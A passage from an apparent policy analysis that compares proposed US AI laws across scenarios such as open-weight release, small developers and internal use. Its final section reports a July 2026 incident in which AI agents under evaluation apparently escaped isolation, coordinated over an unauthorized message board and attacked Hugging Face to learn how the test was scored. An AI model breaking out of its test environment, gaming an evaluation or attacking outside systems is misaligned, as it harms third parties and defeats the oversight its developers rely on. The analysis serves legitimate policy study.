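which happens after about 19 months. S. 2938, S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act would then not apply to the rival's model, however dangerous it was. Even the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would be unavailable, because it covers only frontier models and their derivatives.

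Two details of the FRONTIER Act narrow this gap. Later training counts toward the total, so another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the rival's main training run would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the bill would apply. An emergency order against one model would also cover later models that the same developer distills from it, however little compute they take.

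Warner's July bill handles this case best because it defines a frontier model by what the model can do. According to King & Spalding, the bill's risk board would develop the technical evaluations used to apply that definition and periodically reassess them. A developer could run those evaluations to find out whether the law covered its model, but would need to finish before day 39.

The superintelligence bill would also cover the rival's model, which is nine times over the bill's threshold. Under the same assumption about algorithms, developers would need almost five years to match the original model's abilities with fewer than 10^25 operations.

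### An open-weight release

If the company planned to publish the model's weights on day 60, the deadlines would stay the same, but a decision made after the release could not recall copies already downloaded. The secretary could prevent the release with an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act as late as day 59. The bill would give the secretary little warning, though, because the model card is not due until the release.

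A company might instead sell access on day 60 and publish the weights a few months later. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, the company would have to publish a second report. The rule is sensible because safeguards that work on the company's servers may fail once other people can retrain the model.

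Under S. 2938, a developer that had participated could publish the weights regardless of what the department's testers found. Under S. 5061, the NSA would get the weights 21 days before the public. That would give the government time to prepare its own defenses, but the guidance it sent the company would be of little use once the weights were published.

According to PolicyRisk, the daily fine in S. 5061 runs for as long as the model remains available. A company that released an open-weight model without the NSA's review could take down its own copy, but copies on other people's computers might remain available for decades. Read literally, the bill would fine the company at least $36.5 million a year indefinitely, even though it could not remove those copies. Congress could fix this by ending the daily fine when the company removes its own copies and adding a large fixed penalty for the release.

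Only the superintelligence bill clearly requires approval before anyone can download the weights. That requirement is a major advantage in regulating open-weight models.

### A small developer

Renting the chips for this model's 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $420 million, at the earlier estimate of $14 million per 10^25. A small company could not easily afford that, but a startup with few customers could raise it from investors. Suppose such a startup has earned $20 million and spent $600 million on AI over the past three years.

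The startup would be in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. It would have to publish a model card by day 60, but the card might contain very little about safety. The bill requires the card to report assessments conducted "pursuant to the frontier AI framework", and the startup would have no framework. It could arguably comply by listing the model's languages and intended uses, without reporting any tests for catastrophic risk. A committee could close this loophole by requiring every frontier developer to test for catastrophic risk before release.

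S. 2938 and S. 5061 set the same minimum fines for companies of every size, which would be much harder on the startup than on Google. Ninety days of violation under S. 2938 would cost at least $90 million, four and a half times what the startup had earned in three years, and a judge who thought this excessive could not reduce it. The FRONTIER Act's fines have a maximum but no minimum, so a judge could fit them to the company, but a lenient judge could also fine a large developer very little. A fine based on a percentage of revenue would partly avoid both problems, although it would also have to be based on spending to deter a laboratory with no revenue.

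The startup would need a charter and approval under the superintelligence bill, like the large company. The delay would be harder for the startup to survive because it has no other product to sell.

### A model that stays inside the company

The company might keep the model in-house without releasing it, and use it to write software and design the next model. Duties with deadlines counted back from day 60 would then not arise. Warner's July bill requires access 21 days before a developer introduces a model "into interstate or foreign commerce", which probably does not include internal use. His September bill apparently would not require access either, but its duty to report incidents might still apply.

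Under S. 2938, the company would still have to participate in the testing program, so the Energy Department could examine the model if it knew the model existed.

The FRONTIER Act is stronger here. The company's summaries of the risks of internal use are normally due every three months, so the Commerce Department might learn of the model from them by about day 90. Until then, the company could use the model to work on its successor without telling any official.

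The superintelligence bill would involve the government earliest, through the plan that the company submits before training. The summary by Sanders and Casar does not specify how closely the department would then monitor the model, or whether the company would need permission to start using it internally.

### The July 2026 break-in

An incident in July 2026 is a better test of these provisions than a hypothetical company. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation on AI agents that were supposed to be isolated. An investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI, which later called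 the break-in a "warning shot", said that five agents also ran commands on its own research computers.

All of this happened during testing before any release, so a law that begins at deployment would not have affected it. S. 5061 would not yet have required OpenAI to give the NSA access, and reporting the incident would have been voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The data center moratorium would not have stopped the agents, because they ran on chips that OpenAI already had.

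S. 2938 would probably have applied, assuming OpenAI trained the model with more than 10^26 operations. An escape would not itself count as deployment, because the bill defines deployment as an action by the developer. But the Energy Department could have tested the model earlier, and its tests are supposed to measure the likelihood of this kind of loss of control. If the tests had shown that the agents tended to cooperate in breaking rules, the department could have warned OpenAI. It could not have ordered the company to cancel its own evaluation, and OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in afterward.

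OpenAI would have had to report the incident under the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that any model that breaks out of its test environment has escaped its developer's control, so the event is reportable even if nobody is harmed. Its author is not a lawyer, but this is the natural reading of "loss of control". The post is less careful about the bill's separate category for deception, which applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and which excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably would not have applied.

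The 72-hour deadline would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. The company took nearly two weeks to discover it, so the government might have heard about it two and a half weeks after it began. Hugging Face could have reported the attack earlier if it had noticed it, because the bill also lets members of the public report confidentially.

After learning of the break-in, the commerce secretary might have been able to restrict the model's internal use. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which the bill treats as one way a catastrophe could happen. It is less clear whether damage on the scale the bill requires was a foreseeable result of letting them continue. The secretary would not have had to wait for such damage before acting, and could have let OpenAI keep using the model if it stayed off the internet.

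House members unveiled a kill switch bill after the incident (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026), but late discovery would have delayed a shutdown too.

If the superintelligence bill had been law before OpenAI trained the model, the pause would probably have prevented the training and therefore the incident. After the pause, the result would have depended on the department's monitoring. Officials could have required OpenAI to remove the model's ability to carry out unauthorized cyberattacks, but they would first have had to discover that ability, usually through a cybersecurity evaluation.

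This is a problem for every bill that relies on testing. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its coalition requested an extra examination before internal deployment, but that would help only if the tests were secure. If the Energy Department ran the same agents in a badly isolated laboratory, they might break out of that instead.

None of the bills sets detailed rules for isolating a model during tests. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because the under secretary must set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and could include standards for test environments. The bill's cybersecurity provision covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, but in July the danger came from the model itself.
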